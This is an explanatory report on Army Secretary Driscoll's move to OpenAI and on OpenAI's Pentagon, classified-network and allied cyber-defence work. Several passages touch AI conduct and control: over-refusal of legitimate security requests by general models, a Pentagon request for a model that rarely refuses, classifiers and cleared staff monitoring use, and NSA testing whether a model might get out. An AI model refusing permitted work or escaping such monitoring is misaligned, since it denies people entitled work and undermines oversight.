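Some journalists had long speculated that Driscoll would leave to work on a presidential campaign for Vance. He went to OpenAI instead, at least for now. Axios, Semafor and Michigan Public did not mention a job offer when they reported his resignation.

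Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters on the record that Driscoll "was frustrated with some of his top generals being released". But he first said he was "hearing the same language everybody else is", so he was repeating the common account, not independently confirming it.

### An Army without confirmed leaders

Driscoll's departure left the Army without a Senate-confirmed secretary or chief of staff. On September 3, Trump named Adam Telle acting secretary. As assistant secretary for civil works, Telle oversaw the Army Corps of Engineers and its dams, waterways and flood defences. Trump passed over the undersecretary, who commonly steps in, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump taps Adam Telle as acting Army secretary* (2026).

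Telle had worked mostly in or around Congress, including as chief of staff to Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee and as Trump's chief liaison to the Senate. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the choice excellent. Military Times (2026) reported that Hegseth publicly congratulated Telle and called him "whip smart".

LaNeve's position was less secure. Five months after George's removal, the White House had not formally nominated him as chief of staff, and senators in both parties reportedly doubted his credentials. Parnell said LaNeve had Hegseth's complete trust and that the Pentagon planned to submit the nomination at the best moment. Driscoll's deputy undersecretary, Dave Fitzgerald, was also leaving.

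When Driscoll left, the United States had been fighting Iran for more than six months and had just resumed airstrikes after a lull. He had not commanded the troops in the Middle East, so his exit mainly affected the slower work of staffing and equipping them. He was the second head of a military service to leave during the war, after Navy Secretary John Phelan in April.

Members of both parties regretted Driscoll's departure, but most of the direct attacks on Hegseth came from Democrats. Representative Jason Crow of Colorado, a former Army Ranger, said the Pentagon was "in some cases, rudderless". Republican Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had cast a crucial vote to confirm Hegseth in 2025, also urged Trump to "find a new leader at the Pentagon". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that Hegseth had every authority to choose the people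 he thought best suited to the work.

The closure of the drone project in Europe, the clearest reversal of Driscoll's reforms, came before he left. The merged commands would be harder to undo than the July software directive, because splitting them would mean another large reorganization. Breaking Defense described the Army in September as still in the middle of its push to modernize.

### Hegseth's position since September

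Hegseth kept cutting the senior ranks after Driscoll left. By his September 30 address to the armed forces, he or Trump had fired more than two dozen military leaders or pushed them into retirement, according to PBS News' *Hegseth delivers State of the Force address* (2026). Around then, he also ordered the services to cut a fifth of their generals and admirals. Two months later, neither his office nor the services would discuss how they were meeting the order, according to Myers' *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (2026).

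Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who often opposes Trump, brought eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, accusing him of abusing his office and conducting unauthorized military operations in Iran, Venezuela and Yemen. The House voted 211–204 on November 10 to block the resolution. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections a week earlier and could revive it when they take control in January (Popli, 2026, *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in 2027*).

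On December 2, The Washington Post reported that Trump had asked people close to him who might replace Hegseth. The conversations took place over Thanksgiving at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort, according to four people with knowledge of them. The names included CIA director John Ratcliffe and Ron DeSantis, the departing governor of Florida. The next day, Trump called the report "FALSE AND COMPLETELY WITHOUT MERIT" and said he was very happy with Hegseth's work, according to *Trump Denies Seeking Potential Replacements for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth* (Lee, 2026).

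Trump's denial that he wants to replace Hegseth is not conclusive, because he has sounded out aides before making other personnel changes. Hegseth has protection, notably his long alliance with Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff. His main weakness is the war. Cook (2026) reported in *Trump slams report he wants to replace Pete Hegseth* that it had lasted more than nine months with no peace deal in sight, and that administration officials conceded their handling of it had contributed to the Republicans' midterm losses.

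Parnell said Hegseth intended to stay for all of Trump's term. But *Trump’s Secret Holiday Push to Replace Pentagon Pete Exposed* (Vaillancourt, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties had told senior Pentagon officials they might make his departure a condition of passing the administration's $1.5 trillion defence budget. An administration official also said there was "real fear" that the Senate would not approve any more nominees while Hegseth remained. That would make it harder for the Army to get a confirmed secretary or chief of staff.

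## What does OpenAI do for the US military?

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses of its products. By the time Driscoll left the Army, the company was supplying a chatbot for the Pentagon's office work and had agreed to run its models on classified networks. The publicly recorded payments are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, and none is known to have come from the Army.

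### From a ban to a Pentagon contract

OpenAI promised at its founding to develop AI that "benefits all of humanity", and The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) treats the end of the ban as a retreat from that promise. Google reversed a similar ban a year later.

In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons systems. Rogelberg reported that the companies planned to connect OpenAI's models to Anduril's database of drone threats. Such software might help an operator tell a hostile drone from a bird. The deal was between two companies, so it does not establish that any military unit has used the resulting software.

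OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract on June 16, 2025, the day it launched OpenAI for Government. The contract had a ceiling of $200 million (OpenAI, 2025) and was with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which works on AI for the whole Defense Department. OpenAI for Government took over the company's existing work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories.

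OpenAI gave the examples of helping service members and their families get health care, making purchasing data easier to examine and supporting cyber defence. The Pentagon more bluntly asked for prototypes for frontline warfighting as well as back-office work, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Besides selling software, all four companies agreed to brief officials on what future models may be able to do, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. In return, the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, and data for testing their models.

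The companies also forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest and said the public needed independent assessments. The Pentagon can hardly exclude the companies, since they know the most about their unreleased models, but Khlaaf's objection is strongest if the Pentagon relies on them alone.

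### ChatGPT for office work

OpenAI said on February 9, 2026, that it would put a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). The platform had opened two months earlier with Google's Gemini as its only product, and the Pentagon intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

ChatGPT Mil went live on August 31, the day news of Driscoll's resignation broke. In June, an OpenAI official had expected it to launch in early July. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that, for security, one Pentagon agency builds a separate computing environment for the model, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out.

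The service handles unclassified information, including material too sensitive for a commercial chatbot. OpenAI said the data stays in the government's environment and is not used to train its public models. The Department of War said the service is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can also build custom versions of the chatbot for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

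Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power, which troops in combat may not have.

### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon had also planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Claude's developer, OpenAI's rival Anthropic, signed its own Pentagon contract in July 2025, also worth up to $200 million. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out early in 2026 while negotiating a follow-up deal for classified networks. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose.

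On February 27 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* described this as unprecedented for an American company. The formal designation, which followed in March, restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI hired that June, called the decision "attempted corporate murder".

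Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement for classified networks. He later described the deal as "definitely rushed". Less than a day after Altman's announcement, Trump said the United States had attacked Iran.

OpenAI got a deal and Anthropic was blacklisted, even though OpenAI said it shared both of Anthropic's limits. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was willing to put OpenAI's limits in the contract. The wording probably explains part of the difference. The contract extract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes", the general rule the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic, and ties most of the exceptions to existing law and Pentagon policy. Relations may also have mattered, since Fortune reported that Anthropic had "upset" the Pentagon.

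OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It told the government that it opposed the supply-chain designation, and it asked officials to offer every AI company the same terms.

On March 2, after the deal became public, OpenAI and the Pentagon added clearer language against domestic surveillance. Altman said intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use OpenAI's services without "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

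OpenAI had the classified market to itself only briefly. In May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle, SpaceX and a newer AI company, Reflection. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier.

Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled against one of the designations, finding unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

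The appeals court split 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider the continued use of Claude a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. No later ruling seems to have changed the outcome by early December, so Anthropic has won one of its two cases and remains shut out of Pentagon work.

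### How a classified deployment works

Suppose an intelligence officer wants a summary of two hundred classified reports. The officer types the request on a computer on a classified network, which is separate from the public internet. The request travels to a secure data centre where OpenAI's model runs. OpenAI's safety software can check the request and the answer for forbidden uses, and the model may refuse.

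OpenAI calls this a "cloud-only" deployment. The company does not install its models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those on drones. A model in a distant data centre is poorly suited to flying a drone that may lose its connection, but it could still help headquarters staff plan an attack.

The Pentagon's May announcement covered two classified network levels, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and Level 7 generally refers to more sensitive systems. When OpenAI made its agreement in February, it was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. A contract with Amazon the next month changed that, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*, which relied on reporting by The Information.

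OpenAI said this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, which are programs that sort permitted requests from forbidden ones. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay "in the loop", in OpenAI's phrase, which could mean that they read individual requests or that they only see alerts from the classifiers. The contract's "System Oversight" section might settle this, but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document to The Intercept.

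The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received. This is weak evidence that OpenAI negotiated more oversight than its competitors, because the government had not yet released the competitors' contracts for classified networks.

An amendment dated February 27 also lets OpenAI send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help staff install and use the system. An engineer could therefore work at Central Command's headquarters while it plans operations against Iran. The amendment is not evidence that OpenAI has sent engineers to any such setting.

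Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that one contract document called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then within a day asked The Intercept to disregard that confirmation while the Pentagon investigated. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". Without an undisputed copy of the signed version, outsiders can't tell who is right. But OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse.

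### From paperwork to war planning

Paperwork is the best-documented use of OpenAI's models in the armed forces, but there is far more public information about what ChatGPT Mil can do than about how people use it. On the day it launched, an OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that Northern Command might use it to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies, and that logistics staff might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance records.

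The Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil provide little information about OpenAI's work for the military. In May, before ChatGPT was added to the platform, the department counted 1.3 million users and said GenAI.mil had cut many tasks "from months to days". The platform had 1.7 million users by the start of September, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, but ChatGPT had been available on it for only one day.

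The Pentagon has published its goals for AI on classified networks, but not examples of how it is used. It wants the eight companies' models to combine data from many sources, help staff understand events and support decisions in "complex operational environments". The 2025 contracts also mention intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the engineers were helping to build AI for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language is broad enough to include targeting, but the released pages do not describe OpenAI doing it. OpenAI says its agreement forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

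The best-known reports of AI in combat involve Anthropic's model, Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Claude also supported Maven, Palantir's targeting system. No comparable report seems to have linked OpenAI's models to a particular military operation. That could change as OpenAI and the other seven companies take over Anthropic's former work, much of which would be secret.

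### A small business so far

The $200 million reported in June 2025 for OpenAI's Pentagon contract was a ceiling, the most the Pentagon may pay. By March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, about $2.0 million, or 1 percent of that amount, according to the procurement database HigherGov. A change to the contract moved its end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the award value in the database by one dollar.

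Obligated money is not necessarily spent, and there is no public figure for what the Pentagon has paid. The true total could also be higher. The Pentagon added items to the contract as the project grew, and the government blacked out their descriptions. The Pentagon has also not said what it pays for the classified work. In May it declined to tell the Miami Herald how much each of the eight companies would receive, and an official said some of the formal contracts were still to come.

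OpenAI's largest known military payment came from US Cyber Command, which committed $3.5 million in October 2025 for a year of "AI platform training", according to a separate HigherGov entry. Poulson pointed out that OpenAI board member Paul Nakasone used to lead that command. OpenAI did not answer Poulson's question about how it had handled a possible conflict of interest. Nakasone had left the command by the time he joined the board in 2024, and nothing published connects him with the award.

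In June 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. The two known commitments total $5.5 million, or about five hours of revenue at that rate. Even the full $200 million, spread over the contract's two years, would have been 1 percent of annual revenue, and the share would be smaller if revenue has kept growing since.

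These agreements are also hard to track. Both of OpenAI's deals are "other transaction" agreements, the flexible kind that Driscoll's software directive favoured. USAspending, the government's main public database of contracts, does not include them. The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list but does not publish it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026).

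OpenAI has reasons to want military work despite the small sums. The Bulletin calculated that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine notable AI companies in the last fiscal year, so a supplier that gains the Pentagon's trust can earn far more than OpenAI's known contracts bring in. PYMNTS reported that large corporations also often take government work as a sign that a supplier is trustworthy, and the commercial contracts that follow may be worth more than the government ones.

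### The Army in Driscoll's time

A limited search of public sources found no contract between OpenAI and the Army itself from Driscoll's time as secretary (February 2025 to September 2026), and no record that he took part in the Pentagon's dealings with the company. Both remain possible because the government publishes these agreements poorly.

The known contracts were with defense organizations outside the Army. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the $200 million agreement, is part of the Secretary of Defense's organization, and Cyber Command is a joint command that draws on all the services. The official who entered the $200 million agreement in the procurement records had an Army email address, so Army contracting staff might have handled some of the paperwork, but that would not make the Army the customer or mean that its secretary was involved.

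The Army nevertheless had indirect dealings with OpenAI. It commissioned Kevin Weil while he was the company's product chief, and its soldiers and civilians are among those who can use ChatGPT Mil. The February amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work with "service components", the parts of a combatant command that each service supplies, which include Army headquarters. Driscoll's software directive may also help OpenAI and thousands of other suppliers sell to the Army.

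## What does OpenAI do for allied governments and cyber defence?

Through Daybreak, OpenAI gives allied governments access to AI models that find and fix software flaws. By November 2026 the users included NATO, the EU's cyber agency and the government of Ukraine. The company also sells AI for civilian work to foreign governments, including some that are not democracies.

### Finding and fixing flaws

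A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as read private files. Big programs have millions of lines of code, far more than a security team can check by hand.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a cycle in which models find software flaws and help fix them. Suppose a national cyber agency wants to check the program its hospitals use to book appointments. The model maps the code, searches it for likely flaws and tries to reproduce each one in a test environment. It then identifies who is responsible for the faulty part and drafts a patch. People review the important changes and confirm that the fix works once the hospitals have installed it.

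OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model found that V8 sometimes skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, which could produce an unexpectedly large number. A program that used this number as a position in a list could reach past the end of the list into memory belonging to something else. The model also found a second flaw that could help an attacker break out of the barrier meant to contain such errors. OpenAI reported both flaws to Google, which has fixed the skipped check.

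Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. OpenAI counted 1,885 possible flaws in 65 open-source projects. It produced 661 patches, and the projects' maintainers accepted 458. Some of the findings may be false alarms, and one patch can fix several flaws, so these numbers don't give a success rate. But they suggest that a government with a long list of newly found flaws still has most of the work ahead of it.

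### Why OpenAI restricts access

To prove that a flaw in hospital software is exploitable, a model has to write much of an attack on the hospital. OpenAI therefore screens requests about hacking, but the screening also blocks people doing legitimate security work. Many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days before that August report, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model because the model reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests.

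Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now also calls Daybreak Access, relaxes the screening for people the company has vetted. OpenAI asks applicants about their organization, their security skills and the work they plan to do. It weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could improve security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not share their access.

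The first level, Daybreak Blue, relaxes the safeguards on several general models for tasks such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. The second, Daybreak Red, is for approved organizations and adds specialized models that will write working attacks for authorized tests. In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95 percent of advanced hacking requests under Red, compared with 2 percent under Blue for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is based on.

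Much of that gap comes from Sol refusing requests rather than from a lack of skill. The specialized model was better at turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol scored higher on a test of finding flaws and reporting them clearly. An agency with Blue access therefore gets a model that is good at finding flaws but will refuse most requests to build an attack.

By September 2026, 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval, including defence and law enforcement bodies, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company promised $1 billion in subsidized access and support, starting in the United States, and said it intended to expand the scheme to partner countries within weeks.

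Governments can also benefit without being approved themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and other firms that may use the models in services for their customers. These firms keep control of the models and give customers the results.

### The governments involved

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) named eight countries with Trusted Access partnerships, along with EU institutions. It listed the UK separately, as a partner in cyber security, testing and evaluation. Ukraine and NATO have since joined the public list. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) added details in November, but what each partner receives is still clearer for some than for others.

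| Partner | What it is known to receive |
|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, the Netherlands | Trusted Access for Cyber, with no published details |
| Japan | Membership of GTAC, the government version of the scheme |
| South Korea | The latest cyber models, for institutions that complete authorization |
| France | Access for ANSSI, the national cyber agency |
| Germany | Access for a national cyber agency |
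| Poland | Access for a national cyber agency; the response team CERT Polska has used the models |
| EU institutions | Models for checking software, used by the cyber agency ENISA |
| United Kingdom | Cooperation on cyber security, testing and evaluation |
| Ukraine (since September) | Daybreak for defending civilian infrastructure |
| NATO (disclosed in November) | Cyber models for its core institutions |

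OpenAI had earlier briefed officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on a previous model, according to UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*. The alliance's members are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. New Zealand was not on the July list.

Digital Today reported that GTAC member countries get new models as OpenAI releases them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would supply successors to GPT-5.5-Cyber as quickly as possible.

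The best public evidence that the work is useful comes from Poland. CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software on MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the search and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik then released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

ENISA found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes are available for all of them. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, also reviewed 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent as real. The reviewers used several companies' models, so the result is not OpenAI's alone. They tested source code rather than live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), so an attacker might find some of the flaws hard to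 exploit in practice.

NATO's communications agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's models, and they have used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. 300 billion tokens would equal more than 200 billion English words, though a model may read the same code many times while looking for one flaw. The figure shows that NATO uses the models heavily, but there are no figures on whether they have made its networks safer.

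In early November, participants in Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn organized by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, used Daybreak to build AI agents for "cyber operations". That term is broader than finding and patching flaws, which is how OpenAI usually describes Daybreak's purpose. The organizers emphasized human oversight.

Ukraine's access is explicitly for civilian systems. Its response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, according to OpenAI. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco announced the agreement on September 23, three weeks after Driscoll left the Army. Driscoll had carried Trump's peace plan to Kyiv the year before, but nothing public connects him with the agreement. Baker had demonstrated the models to South Korean ministries in May, so OpenAI already had someone doing this kind of diplomacy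 when it hired Driscoll.

### OpenAI for Countries and "democratic AI"

OpenAI for Countries, the infrastructure programme George Osborne leads, has a wider purpose than Daybreak. In a paper on the programme's approach to security, OpenAI listed three aims: keeping its technological lead, keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America, and building a coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI". Partner countries also commit to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres in the United States. The company consults US officials, including those who control technology exports, about these partnerships.

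OpenAI contrasts democratic AI with AI that authoritarian governments use to "consolidate power". But the term democratic AI combines how a government uses AI with where the AI comes from. A model that a French company built under French law and sold to Germany would be democratic in any ordinary sense, but it would not be "U.S.-built". A monarchy could also buy an American model and use it to watch its critics, so calling the technology democratic does not settle whether a buyer will use it democratically.

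### Which countries qualify?

OpenAI addressed this problem more directly in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published on July 8. It wrote that it expects to prioritize US allies and partners, but that "alliance or partner status is not enough on its own". It conceded that some important partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those countries, it said, a shared strategic interest with the United States may count but should not be decisive by itself.

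The company will also consider democratic governance, individual and human rights, oversight, the strength of a country's laws and the risks of the project. Even if a partner passes, OpenAI can refuse a specific use, and it can suspend or end the partnership if serious problems persist.

These are sensible criteria, but OpenAI set no minimum for any of them. A country with no national elections could still qualify if the company judged a project safe enough. OpenAI compares its future decisions to case law, in which each ruling guides the next. It promised to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. It did not promise to publish them, so outsiders may see which countries OpenAI accepts without learning why.

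On November 2, the day OpenAI announced Driscoll's appointment, Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The crown prince then watched OpenAI sign four agreements. The UAE is a US partner ruled by hereditary monarchs, and it has no political parties.

Under one of OpenAI's Abu Dhabi deals, its models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). A pilot already covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Mubadala, the emirate's investment fund, will use AI to analyse investments. Inception42, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses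 and schools across the UAE.

During the same visit, the state oil company ADNOC signed a multi-year deal to use OpenAI's Frontier product, according to *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These agreements do not break the July rule because it covers only national security and law enforcement, and checking food imports is neither. If the rule did apply, the UAE would do badly on democratic governance and independent oversight, though the permit project looks fairly low-risk.

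The five-year agreement is harder to assess because "government" could include the police or the security services. If either wanted the models, OpenAI would have to apply its rule to a country that fails several of its tests. OpenAI might also have a financial reason to be lenient, because Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round worth $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If OpenAI asked Driscoll to advise such a government, US legal limits on that work could also apply.

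### Dependence on an American supplier

Many European governments want more control over the technology they rely on. After the February agreement, while OpenAI was exploring a contract with NATO, Techzine predicted that national governments there would not easily follow the alliance because of concerns about sovereignty. Agencies in France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands have since accepted OpenAI's cyber tools, but letting a security team use a model is a much smaller commitment than using it throughout a ministry.

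An ally that depends on these models is exposed to decisions by OpenAI, which can refuse or withdraw access, and by the US government, which can restrict exports. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic concerned US military work, but it showed how abruptly the US government can turn against an American AI company.

OpenAI responds that waiting is more dangerous, because attackers will soon have similar models and the balance of power could shift towards authoritarian states if democracies go without advanced AI. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports the claim about attackers. It reports that most assessments suggest China either already has comparable cyber capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

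This is a good reason for allies to use advanced AI now, but not to use only OpenAI's. The European agencies seem to agree. ENISA and CERT-EU compared several suppliers' models, and Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications agency, said the agency's usage data would help it "evaluate competing solutions". Using AI to find flaws also makes an agency less dependent on its supplier than most software does, since a patched program stays patched if the agency later loses access. The risk of dependence would grow if agencies began to rely on OpenAI's agents to monitor their networks every day.

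### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Both companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found.

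On December 5 the companies responded in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Daybreak's usual method, telling the maker and waiting for a patch, works less well here. Google could fix V8 and send the new version to Chrome users. But if a widely used form of encryption failed, governments, banks and manufacturers would have to replace it, which could take years. Anyone who knew the weakness could exploit it in the meantime, so there is a case for keeping it secret.

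But allies use much of the same cryptography, and the NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. An allied government might reasonably worry that Washington would learn of a weakness first. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

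## What military uses does OpenAI rule out?

Part of Driscoll's job at OpenAI is to advise on the "responsible" use of AI. OpenAI has explained what that means for military work in its February agreement with the Pentagon and in its July principles, which apply to all its national security and law enforcement partnerships. In February, OpenAI announced that it would not let its technology direct autonomous weapons. The July principles could allow weapons that choose their own targets, as long as people set the limits beforehand.

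OpenAI announced three "red lines" in February and published some of the contract wording behind them. The published wording is narrower than the red lines, so a fair comparison has to include all three versions.

| Subject | February red line | Published contract wording | July principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | No unauthorized or unconstrained monitoring by any government of people under its jurisdiction |
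| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No system that removes or limits appropriate human judgment over the use of force |
| High-stakes decisions | No automated high-stakes decisions | No taking over of decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No automated decisions about a person's rights, liberty or safety without appropriate human judgment |
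| Unlawful acts | None | Lawful uses only | No help with war crimes, other gross abuses or evading oversight |

The July principles are stricter than the contract on decisions about individuals but looser than the February red line on weapons. Their limits on surveillance are broader in some ways and weaker in others. The principles also have less legal force than the contract, which binds the Pentagon, because they are a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

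### "All lawful purposes"

The contract begins by letting the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". Its limits on weapons and high-stakes decisions apply only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires a human role. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, objected that the Pentagon can change its policies whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called most of the wording after "all lawful purposes" "window dressing".

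In its announcement, OpenAI had tried to address the first objection by writing that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, added that OpenAI "intended" the words "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing.

In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argued that the published wording does not achieve this. US courts normally take such phrases to mean the law in force when the parties carry out the contract. One of their main precedents is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting rules if they took over failing ones, under contracts that told the banks to follow all applicable statutes. Congress then abolished those rules. According to Howard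 and Versweyveld, the Supreme Court held that the banks had to obey new laws, although the government might owe them damages. Parties who want to fix the law at a certain date write a "freezing clause", and OpenAI has not published one.

Howard and Versweyveld's argument is very strong on Congress, since a company's contract with the Pentagon can't stop Congress from legislating. It is a little weaker on Pentagon policy, because the contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023. That gives OpenAI some basis for saying that the 2023 version still applies, though Howard and Versweyveld consider the sentence containing the citation a mere description of the directive.

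The question has become more pressing since February. In June, Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December. If a new version drops a safeguard, OpenAI and the Pentagon may disagree about which version governs their contract.

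### Surveillance

The original contract protected Americans' "private information". Axios reported that this term would not have covered location, web browsing and financial data that the government buys from commercial brokers. After a public backlash, Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. The wording OpenAI published on March 2 bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also bans "deliberate" tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

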